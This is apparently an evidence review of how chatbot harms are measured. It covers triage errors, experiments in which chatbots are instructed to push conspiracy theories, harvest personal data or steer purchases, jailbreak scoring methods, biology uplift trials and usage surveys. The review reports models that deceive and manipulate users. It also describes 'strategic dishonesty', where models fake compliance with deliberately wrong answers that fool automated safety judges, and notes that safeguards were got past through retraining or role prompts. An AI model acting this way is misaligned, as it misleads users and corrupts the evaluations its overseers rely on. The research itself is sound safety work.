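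ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of its 64 replies about clear emergencies (51.6%). That figure has been widely repeated, but it can't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, because it comes from only four written cases about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 replies. The results suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies but can fail when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to develop.

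In borderline cases, the share of ChatGPT Health's recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the researchers added a friend's reassurance or alarm, though nearly all of them stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The crisis banner was also too erratic for users to learn when to depend on it. It appeared in all 16 replies to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message.

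Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam more than a consultation. The model had to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. They varied the format while giving the same 60 cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often the models recommended too little urgency in the four emergency cases.

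| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 17% | 35% |
| **Wording a patient might use** | 21% | 50% |

Two language models assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels, and every miss was an answer they had rated "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to get care the same day. A typical reply to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results was to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 cases, 60% of prose answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't yet know. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but the test ended after the model's answer.

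In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that models perform better when patients can write naturally. In their first experiment, three models recommended emergency care for an asthma case in 0 to 24% of letter answers and 100% of prose answers. The later experiment, on the original cases, found the reverse, and they now say their earlier claim doesn't hold in general. They also acknowledge that each format produced a separate reply, so a model may really have given less urgent advice in prose.

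The objection is a convincing reason not to treat the 51.6% as a measure of how often people would receive dangerous advice. A figure that moves from 17% to 50% with the format of the answer is too unstable for that, and a physician who reviewed the disputed asthma case doubted that it was a clear emergency. But the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it. OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. In the asthma case that included test results, ChatGPT Health recommended waiting in 13 of 16 variants. Under the same exam-style rules, the six other models recommended emergency care in all 12 of their replies to the standard version. This difference suggests a weakness in the product as well as in the test.

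Neither side of the dispute studied patients, so the dispute is about how often answers are dangerous, not how often people act on them. Conditional advice may be medically sound and still fail if the reader remembers "check your glucose" but forgets "go to hospital if you can't". Participants in Bean and colleagues' study did not retain even simpler messages.

### Reported actions and observed choices

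Three quarters of the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported following a chatbot's advice. In Bean and colleagues' trial, users named no relevant condition in at least half of the conversations where the model had suggested one. The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Someone who takes up one suggestion out of several has followed the advice, even if they drop the one their life depends on. A high rate of following advice therefore doesn't guarantee that users take up the most important suggestions.

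Self-reports cover what people did in their own lives over several weeks, but they depend on memory, and participants may say they followed advice because they think the researchers hope so. Self-reports therefore probably overstate how often people acted on advice. Observed choices avoid both problems, but choosing "call an ambulance" on a screen is easier than calling one, which means frightening the family and perhaps feeling foolish. Observed choices may therefore overstate how readily people would take drastic steps.

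Chatbots could do better or worse with real patients than with invented cases. Someone in pain can answer questions that a written case doesn't cover and has more reason to keep asking, so Bean and colleagues' participants may have given the models less information than real patients would. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue the opposite about their own cases, whose tidy descriptions include details that patients often leave out. Fear may make real patients read more carefully, or it may make them seize on the most comforting line. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji treats performance in real triage as the decisive test for such systems, and one on which human clinicians still do better.

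Even a trial with real patients couldn't fully show the harm from wrong answers, because researchers can't knowingly give harmful advice to people who might act on it. Luettgau and colleagues studied real problems but removed the harmful replies. Only 22 people would have seen one, far too few to affect the average well-being of all 2,302. To study wrong answers in larger numbers, researchers have to use invented patients. Evidence of what happens when a person with a real illness acts on a wrong answer comes mainly from reports of individual injuries.

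## Experiments with chatbots built or instructed to mislead

The nurse's chatbot gave a wrong dose by accident, but some chatbots mislead because the people who set them up retrained the model to drop its safeguards or gave it hidden instructions. Researchers have tested how far people go along with such chatbots, and whether a model without safeguards misleads people more than an ordinary one.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

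Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies with 3,996 US adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue for or against the theory. In every study except the third, the instructions also let the chatbot invent evidence. People typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

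Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained so that it almost never refused a request. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. Study 3 used the standard model with an instruction to argue only with accurate and truthful claims.

| | Participants | Chatbot argued for the theory when told to | False claims when arguing for it | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
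|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1: safeguards removed** | 1,092 | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| **Study 2: standard model** | 814 | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| **Study 3: true claims only** | 818 | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two studies, the chatbot moved people, on average, about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. But in Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it than it made them firm believers. Part of the gap may be because people started at 55 on average, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

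### What removing the safeguards added

Belief rose 1.7 points more with the retrained model than with the standard one, but that difference may be due to chance, as the data are consistent with anything from 0.4 points less to 3.9 points more. Removing the safeguards added little harm because the standard model already followed its instructions in nearly every conversation, and people believed both versions. Jones and colleagues didn't need a jailbroken model either. For their experiments on wrong quiz answers, they gave an ordinary GPT-4.5 written permission to produce false information.

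In the expected-harm product, removing safeguards raises the chance that a model gives a harmful answer, but for this request that chance was already close to its maximum with GPT-4o. FAR.AI's retraining was meant to stop refusals without changing the model's abilities, so there was no particular reason for the retrained version to be more convincing. The result therefore applies to requests that the ordinary model accepts, and doesn't show that safeguards are useless against requests it normally refuses, such as those for dangerous instructions.

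The comparison is also slightly weaker than a randomised one, because Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately. But the groups were similar in age, sex and political views, and only a large hidden difference between them could conceal a major effect.

### An instruction to use only true claims

The truth instruction in Study 3 cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left the case against conspiracy theories almost as persuasive as before. It worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try. Often it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest it did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. Together these give

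0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the 4.6 that the researchers measured. Of the total reduction of about 7 points, some 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model didn't do as it was told. Costello and colleagues give most of the credit to the latter, but by this arithmetic the weaker arguments mattered slightly more.

Belief still rose because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, a practice called paltering. It might correctly say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens and let the reader conclude that these governments are spraying chemicals from aircraft today. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in Studies 1 and 2, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Fact-checking those conversations sentence by sentence would have understated how misleading they were overall.

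Study 3 had no preregistration of its own, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two studies, although age had no reliable link to how much people's views shifted. A larger problem is that someone who wants to mislead people won't add an instruction to tell the truth. The instruction could help only if the model's developer imposed it on everyone who builds a chatbot with the model. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

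### Newer models

Costello and colleagues published the first three studies in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They later added a fourth, in which 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models with its standard safeguards in place. The table shows the results for chatbots instructed to promote the theory.

| | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
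|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| **Grok 4** | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Instructed to make people believe the theory more, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people came away believing the theory less. The claim in the paper's abstract that the model "almost entirely refused" is slightly overstated, since it complied about one time in five. Still, the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't follow such instructions.

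Removing GPT-5.2's safeguards could therefore do far more damage than removing GPT-4o's did. If a retrained GPT-5.2 persuaded people as well as Grok 4, a 14-point fall in belief would become a 21-point rise. Nobody has tested this. It would also be easier for someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory to use one of the models that already comply.

Among the three models that usually complied, Gemini 3 Pro made the largest share of false claims and persuaded people least, while Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share and persuaded them most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the finding that mostly accurate conversations also misled people. An earlier experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), found that people rated ordinary news headlines 14 percentage points less accurately after reading deceptive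 explanations than they did with no feedback.

### What users thought of the misleading chatbot

People in Study 1 preferred the chatbot that promoted their conspiracy theory to the one that argued against it. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8) and said it gave them more new information (6.2 out of 10, against 5.1). They also found it more collaborative and about as unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but it rose more among people the chatbot had misled (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). Results with the standard model in Study 2 were similar.

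Flattery may partly explain the preference, because participants had picked theories they half believed and the chatbot that promoted the theory was agreeing with them. The preference may not hold for every model. When Costello and colleagues pooled conversations from all four studies, keeping only those in which the chatbot followed its instructions, they reported somewhat higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They don't explain the conflict.

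Participants who trusted AI more at the start moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Corrections

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation and fell to 10 after the correction. On average, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below.

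Among people in Study 1 who heard only the case against their theory, belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level. Among those who were misled and then corrected, it ended only about half as far below. It is encouraging that the correction more than undid the effect of the false case, but people were left believing the theory more than if they had talked to the honest chatbot in the first place.

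The correction was also unusually good. It came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript and the first chatbot's hidden instructions, so it could address exactly what the person had been told. Outside an experiment, a misled user may never learn that anything was wrong, or may read a general article about the theory months later. Costello and colleagues couldn't test whether a late correction works as well, because it would be unethical to leave people misled for months.

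### Why beliefs changed more than posts

In Study 4, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Chatbots that promoted the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically reliable. The share fell by 21 points with GPT-5.2.

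Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, that caution prevented some of the harm the false beliefs could have caused. But each group had only about 160 people, and an increase of 9 points would matter if it were real. Concern for reputation also gives no protection when the action is private, such as skipping an appointment because of a false theory about vaccines.

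### Chatbots built to collect personal information

A chatbot can also harm people who don't believe anything false, by getting them to hand over something valuable during the conversation. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested this at King's College London with 502 people and 12 chatbots. They combined three open models with four sets of instructions:

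- **Ordinary:** the chatbot just talked to the user.
- **Direct:** it asked for personal details at every turn.
- **Useful first:** it answered the user's question, then asked for details.
- **Sympathetic:** it also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and promised confidentiality.

The models refused when the researchers plainly told them to ask users for personal information, but complied when the instructions gave them a role such as investigator or detective. The researchers therefore had to get round the safeguards, which was not necessary in the experiment with GPT-4o and conspiracy theories, but this took only a few lines of text.

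Participants could talk about whatever they liked and knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. More than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people who saw a form asking for it. Age, hobbies and country were the most common details, and some people revealed their income or health conditions. King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) says that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. This ratio is less alarming than it sounds because the ordinary chatbots seldom asked for personal data and collected almost none.

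The direct and useful-first chatbots collected the most data, but many people noticed the data collection. One participant wrote of feeling "interrogated", and others gave false names. Zhan and colleagues checked some answers against the recruitment website's records and confirmed 40 cases of false data. Of these, 33 came from people talking to the direct or useful-first chatbots, 4 from the sympathetic one and 3 from the ordinary one. People trusted the sympathetic chatbot as much as the ordinary one, and none complained of discomfort. It collected less data than the other malicious chatbots, but a larger share of that data was probably true.

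This is some of the better evidence that a warm manner can change what people do as well as how they feel, although the sympathetic chatbot also asked more relevant questions. The participants were online research workers who had each completed at least 500 tasks. They were used to giving researchers personal details and may have assumed that a study would keep their data safe. The trial also doesn't show how much damage a criminal could do with someone's age, hobbies and country.

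### Hidden aims in money, health and shopping

Several teams have given ordinary models a hidden aim and measured how much they swayed users. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary purchases or personal conflicts with an AI assistant, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an assistant with a hidden harmful aim, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. In the purchases, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistant, while the paper gives two figures for the neutral one, 28.3% and 35.8%. At least three quarters of people in every group called their assistant helpful.

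The team gave another version of the assistant a list of established manipulation tactics, but this version led to no more harmful choices than the one with only the hidden aim. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found much the same on a larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal, another talked to a model that was also told to manipulate, and a third read one-sided information cards.

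In conversations about public policy, the instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the researchers detected no difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because people noticed them. The instructions did make the chatbot more effective on some measures in the conversations about investments and food supplements. Overall, the number of manipulative replies a model gave was a poor guide to its effect on users, as was the removal of GPT-4o's safeguards.

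Crude manipulation may make people wary. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, first tested a manipulative adviser on 12 people. They often recognised what it was doing, so the team made it subtler for the main experiment.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured this trade-off between influence and concealment by having 2,012 regular readers choose a real e-book. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intentions, that figure fell to 40.7%, and the share of people who reported noticing any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%.

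Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot may have talked people into liking the book, or the book may simply have been good. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. The experiment therefore shows how easily a seller could steer customers, but not how much the customers would lose.

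### Undecided people and assigned chatbots

Costello and colleagues excluded firm believers and firm sceptics, so their finding that true and false arguments work about equally well applies to people who haven't made up their minds. Sceptics may react differently, since true arguments had an advantage in Jones and colleagues' experiments when people were already confident. A misleading chatbot would probably be less persuasive to someone who already has good reason to think a theory false.

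Researchers also chose which chatbot participants talked to. Someone who seeks out a chatbot that shares their suspicions may be more receptive than a paid volunteer, but may already believe them too strongly to change much. The chatbot could still harden that belief or suggest ways to act on it, even though the person's rating on a scale of 0 to 100 might hardly change. People who choose a chatbot as a companion may also talk to it for months, while most of these experiments allowed only a few minutes.

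The experiment that comes closest to a longer relationship lasted seven days. It appears in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a paper on scams in which criminals build up an online friendship or romance before asking for money. Participants exchanged messages with a human operator and with a language model. They came to trust the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. Because they didn't know that one of their partners was a machine, their trust may not carry over to a program that people know is a chatbot.

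## Tests of whether jailbroken answers work for the people who ask for them

A chatbot can spread a conspiracy theory just by convincing its reader, but its instructions usually have to be correct to work. Many tests of safeguards ignore this difference. Researchers send a model a set of forbidden requests and report the attack success rate, which is often just the share of requests the model didn't refuse. By that measure, the answer "gather your materials, then assemble them carefully" is a successful jailbreak, although nobody could build anything from it.

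Developers need to know whether safeguards hold, and they can find out by counting refusals. But the number of requests a model fails to refuse overestimates the harm to other people, because a jailbroken answer can be empty, wrong or impossible to carry out.

### Scoring how useful an answer looks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal 0 and marks every other answer on how specific and convincing it is, so a vague reply scores low. They also noticed that jailbreaks could make a model get more ordinary exam questions wrong.

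In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to find which features make an answer harmful. Answers that were both actionable and informative were the most useful for causing harm, and the team built a measure called HarmScore from those two features.

Both methods are better than counting refusals, but they mostly measure whether an answer looks useful. A reader who isn't a chemist can see that instructions are detailed without being able to tell that they are wrong. Language models, which do most of the scoring because human experts are expensive, can make the same mistake.

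### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They took multiple-choice biology questions and maths problems and made models refuse them, either by instruction or by retraining. They also reworded some maths problems to sound sinister, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb, so that a model's own safeguards would block them. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

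jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The second figure excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the model gives. In one problem about a worker's pay rises, the correct answer was 20 kilograms of cargo. After the researchers changed the cargo to contraband and jailbroke the model, it reasoned at length but answered 7.

The worst jailbreak method reduced a model's accuracy in maths by 92%. A drop that large would take a model from solving 94% of school maths problems to solving about 8%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, and a method's success at getting answers did not predict how accurate they were. Ranking jailbreaks by refusals alone could therefore rate one that produces nonsense as highly as one that produces the model's best work.

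Nikolić and colleagues found that larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones. Later results from more capable models are less reassuring. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's models on biology and other science questions. The average loss fell from 33.1% for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, to 7.7% for the strongest, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the most effective jailbreak. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

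Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long plan. In the ten-step attack worked through earlier, a loss of 7.7% would lower the accuracy of each step from 90% to 83% and the chance of a flawless plan from 35% to about 16%. Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses on reasoning questions than on recall questions, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task. Their main results may understate how much a jailbreak damages a plan the model has to write from scratch, because they come from multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always one of the options.

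### Checking the steps and their order

Harmless questions can show that a jailbreak makes a model less accurate, but not whether a particular answer to a forbidden request would work. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried to check such answers directly. Their method, SEAV, uses a language model and web searches in four stages:

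1. The model splits an answer into separate steps and keeps their wording.
2. It searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant to the request.
3. It works out from a shuffled list which steps must come before others, then compares the result with the order in the answer.
4. It scores from 0 to 1 how well somebody could carry out the whole procedure. Any score above 0.25, the mark for a minimally actionable answer, counts as a success.

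The third stage matters because correct steps in the wrong order can be useless, as in a recipe that ices a cake before baking it. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of step order on 137 ordinary how-to guides. Among the guides SEAV accepted, an impossible order changed its verdict 61% of the time, while a different but workable order changed it about 10% of the time. An impossible order changed StrongREJECT's verdict only 1.5% of the time.

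The team then applied SEAV to multi-step answers that four existing collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Collection | Labelled as successes | Still successes under SEAV | Reclassified as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **JailbreakBench** | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| **WildGuardMix** | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| **GPTFuzz** | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| **JailbreakQR** | 77 | 77 | 0% |

SEAV rejected 58 of the 245 answers, or 24%, mostly because they contained false claims or incoherent procedures. Wu and colleagues describe these rejections as disagreements with the old labels, since nobody independently established which label was right.

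The true share of useless answers could be higher. SEAV checks what an answer contains better than what it leaves out, so instructions such as "tighten until secure" can pass without the details somebody would need. Wu and colleagues also tested SEAV on 154 answers that models had apparently made wrong on purpose, and it counted 42.2% of them as successes. Five other methods counted more of them as successes, from 57.1% to 95.5% (StrongREJECT). The true share could also be lower, because a correct step that no web page confirms may look false.

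### Answers that are wrong on purpose

The 154 answers came from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025). Panfilov and colleagues call it strategic dishonesty when a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a plausible answer that is deliberately wrong. In one example, a model explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

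Researchers gave more than 80 models a set of harmful requests and told them they could refuse, comply or pretend to comply, with an example of each. Many models pretended more often than they refused. Others, including GPT-5, almost never pretended, and even models from the same company differed, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Models may have pretended more often than they would in ordinary use because the option was spelled out, though OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar replies in their own safety tests.

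Panfilov and colleagues next told models to write fake answers and ran the results through eight automatic judges, including StrongREJECT and HarmScore. Fakes from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled all eight, and more capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes. A model that often writes such fakes would look far more dangerous in a safety test than it is. In three open models, the researchers' detector, which uses the model's internal activity, flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. Users of commercial chatbots can't see that activity and have to judge by the text alone.

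An attacker who trusts a fake answer may waste months and a lot of money on a plan that cannot work, and in this case overreliance protects the victim. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, argue that misleading answers may deter people more effectively than refusals, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. That is plausible, but their experiment did not compare the two, and Panfilov and colleagues did not test human users.

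Fake answers would also endanger people who ask dangerous-sounding questions for good reasons. Suppose a nurse asks how much of a drug would kill a child, to check whether a prescribed dose is dangerously close. If the chatbot refused, the nurse would look the figure up in a reference book. But the nurse might trust a plausible false figure, with no reason to suspect that the chatbot had classed the question as malicious. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers not to encourage models to give fake answers, partly because the behaviour could spread to harmless subjects.

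### Novices in a real laboratory

Even a correct answer may not help someone who lacks the skill to use it. Researchers test this with uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with or without a model. Two biology trials published in February 2026 both used models from around mid-2025.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much models can help novices without those filters. It did not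 test jailbroken answers, which might have been worse.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the data are consistent with models cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers pooled results from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they couldn't rule out no effect. People with models also got further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The models seem to have been more useful for getting started than for finishing.

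Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. One of the trial's organisers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the predictions were too high for both groups, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate benefit.

### Novices at a computer

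Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit in tasks that people could do on a computer. Their 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult questions and programming tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models.

The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds, although the paper presents it as how many times more accurate people with models were. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, and people with models still got more than four fifths of the work wrong. Novices with models outscored experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows as much as a virologist.

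Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left the models' ordinary safeguards in place. The abstract reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information that someone could misuse. But the underlying measure only counts people whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, and some of them may have asked nothing that a safeguard would block. The figure suggests that safeguards seldom stopped people from doing these tasks, but it doesn't show that nine in ten carried out a jailbreak.

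The two trials are compatible, because a model can answer a written question, but a person in a laboratory also has to choose the right materials and handle them properly. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because videos show how an experienced person does the work.

Developers also run their own trials before releasing a model. Reflection, an AI company, describes one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either an early version of its model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a hypothetical biology task. This design measures how much more a new model helps than one already available, and that difference can be small even if both models help a great deal. Reflection says the trial was too small for statistical significance and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

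### Whether novices could recognise bad guidance

An attacker who can spot a model's errors can fix them, so it matters whether users can tell good guidance from bad. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about 83% of people with models tried to check the answers, but people with models still judged their own results poorly. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. People without models were more overconfident, scoring about 35% at the same stated confidence.

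Participants also failed to use much of the correct information the models offered, as happened in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. On one set of questions, models alone scored 60.5%, while people using models scored 42.2%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or to ask a good follow-up question, though the study did not directly measure whether people noticed errors. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models grew more convinced that models would have helped. Using the models evidently made people more doubtful of them, but a novice can doubt a model in general without knowing which of its instructions to ignore.

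*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, found that wrong choices contributed to many of the failures on one task. Sixty people with access to models had requested materials for it. Many requested several alternatives, and by their last attempt 27 of the 60 were using the wrong ones. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method. The original trial had made it look as though most failed for lack of practical skill, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded.

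That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. Their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Wrong choices ruled out 31 people, and 17 chose correctly but then failed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, though some participants may have made wrong choices on their own. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so better models may already be removing the barrier that stopped the most people in this task.

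### Why errors are poor protection

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that more experienced people benefited more, but they could examine this for only one task and had deliberately recruited people with very little experience. Their trial therefore can't show what a trained biologist would gain.

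Beginners can also become more skilled at using models. METR points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability combined with its users' skill at using it. For example, 40% of the volunteers with models never uploaded a picture of their work, although a picture might have helped the model spot a problem. An attacker with a year to practise, or with software that makes the model easier to use, might do better than a volunteer with a four-hour introduction. But the volunteers had a stocked laboratory and could try as often as they liked, and an attacker might have neither advantage.

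A failed attack can still hurt people, since a faulty procedure with dangerous materials can injure the attacker, a flatmate or the firefighters who come to help. A wrong answer can also hurt people who jailbreak a chatbot for advice on their own drug use. A measure that counts every incorrect answer as a failed jailbreak would record all of these cases as harmless. Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse some requests whether or not its answer would be right, and they intend SEAV to be used alongside tests of refusal.

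Some forbidden answers don't need to be correct to work. Wu and colleagues sampled 807 answers from jailbreak collections, and only about 40% contained a procedure with several steps. A threatening message or a scam letter has no procedure to get wrong, and it works if it frightens or deceives the person who receives it. StrongREJECT scores how convincing a text is, which is a better guide to the harm from a scam letter than whether its claims are true.

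## Surveys and records of ordinary use

The first factor in the expected-harm product is the number of answers chatbots give, which experiments cannot measure. Pollsters estimate it by asking people how they use chatbots, and companies can count their users' messages. Surveys and company records also provide some evidence, though much weaker, of how often people act on the answers and come to harm.

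### How many people ask about serious matters

The Pew Research Center (2026) put the share of US adults who use chatbots at 51% in June 2026. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one.

Health is a common reason for using chatbots. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) analysed the same June survey of 3,488 people and found that 34% of all adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Emotional support is a less common reason, reported by one adult in ten in the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

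Other polls give somewhat different figures, partly because the questions differ. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of 1,343 adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports 25%, from a Gallup survey in late 2025. Most people still use older sources too. In KFF's poll, 80% had asked a health professional in the past year and 68% had used a search engine.

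The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) had put the number at about 200 million, or one in four of more than 800 million regular users. OpenAI doesn't explain how it identifies a health question, and its examples range from understanding a lab result to building a healthier routine. Many of the 300 million may therefore have asked questions where a wrong answer couldn't hurt them.

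### Acting without a second opinion

Kikuchi and colleagues did not report what people did with the answers. KFF asked about one possible next step, which was seeing a professional. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they had followed up with a doctor or other provider, and of those who had asked about their mental health, 42% said they had seen a mental health professional.

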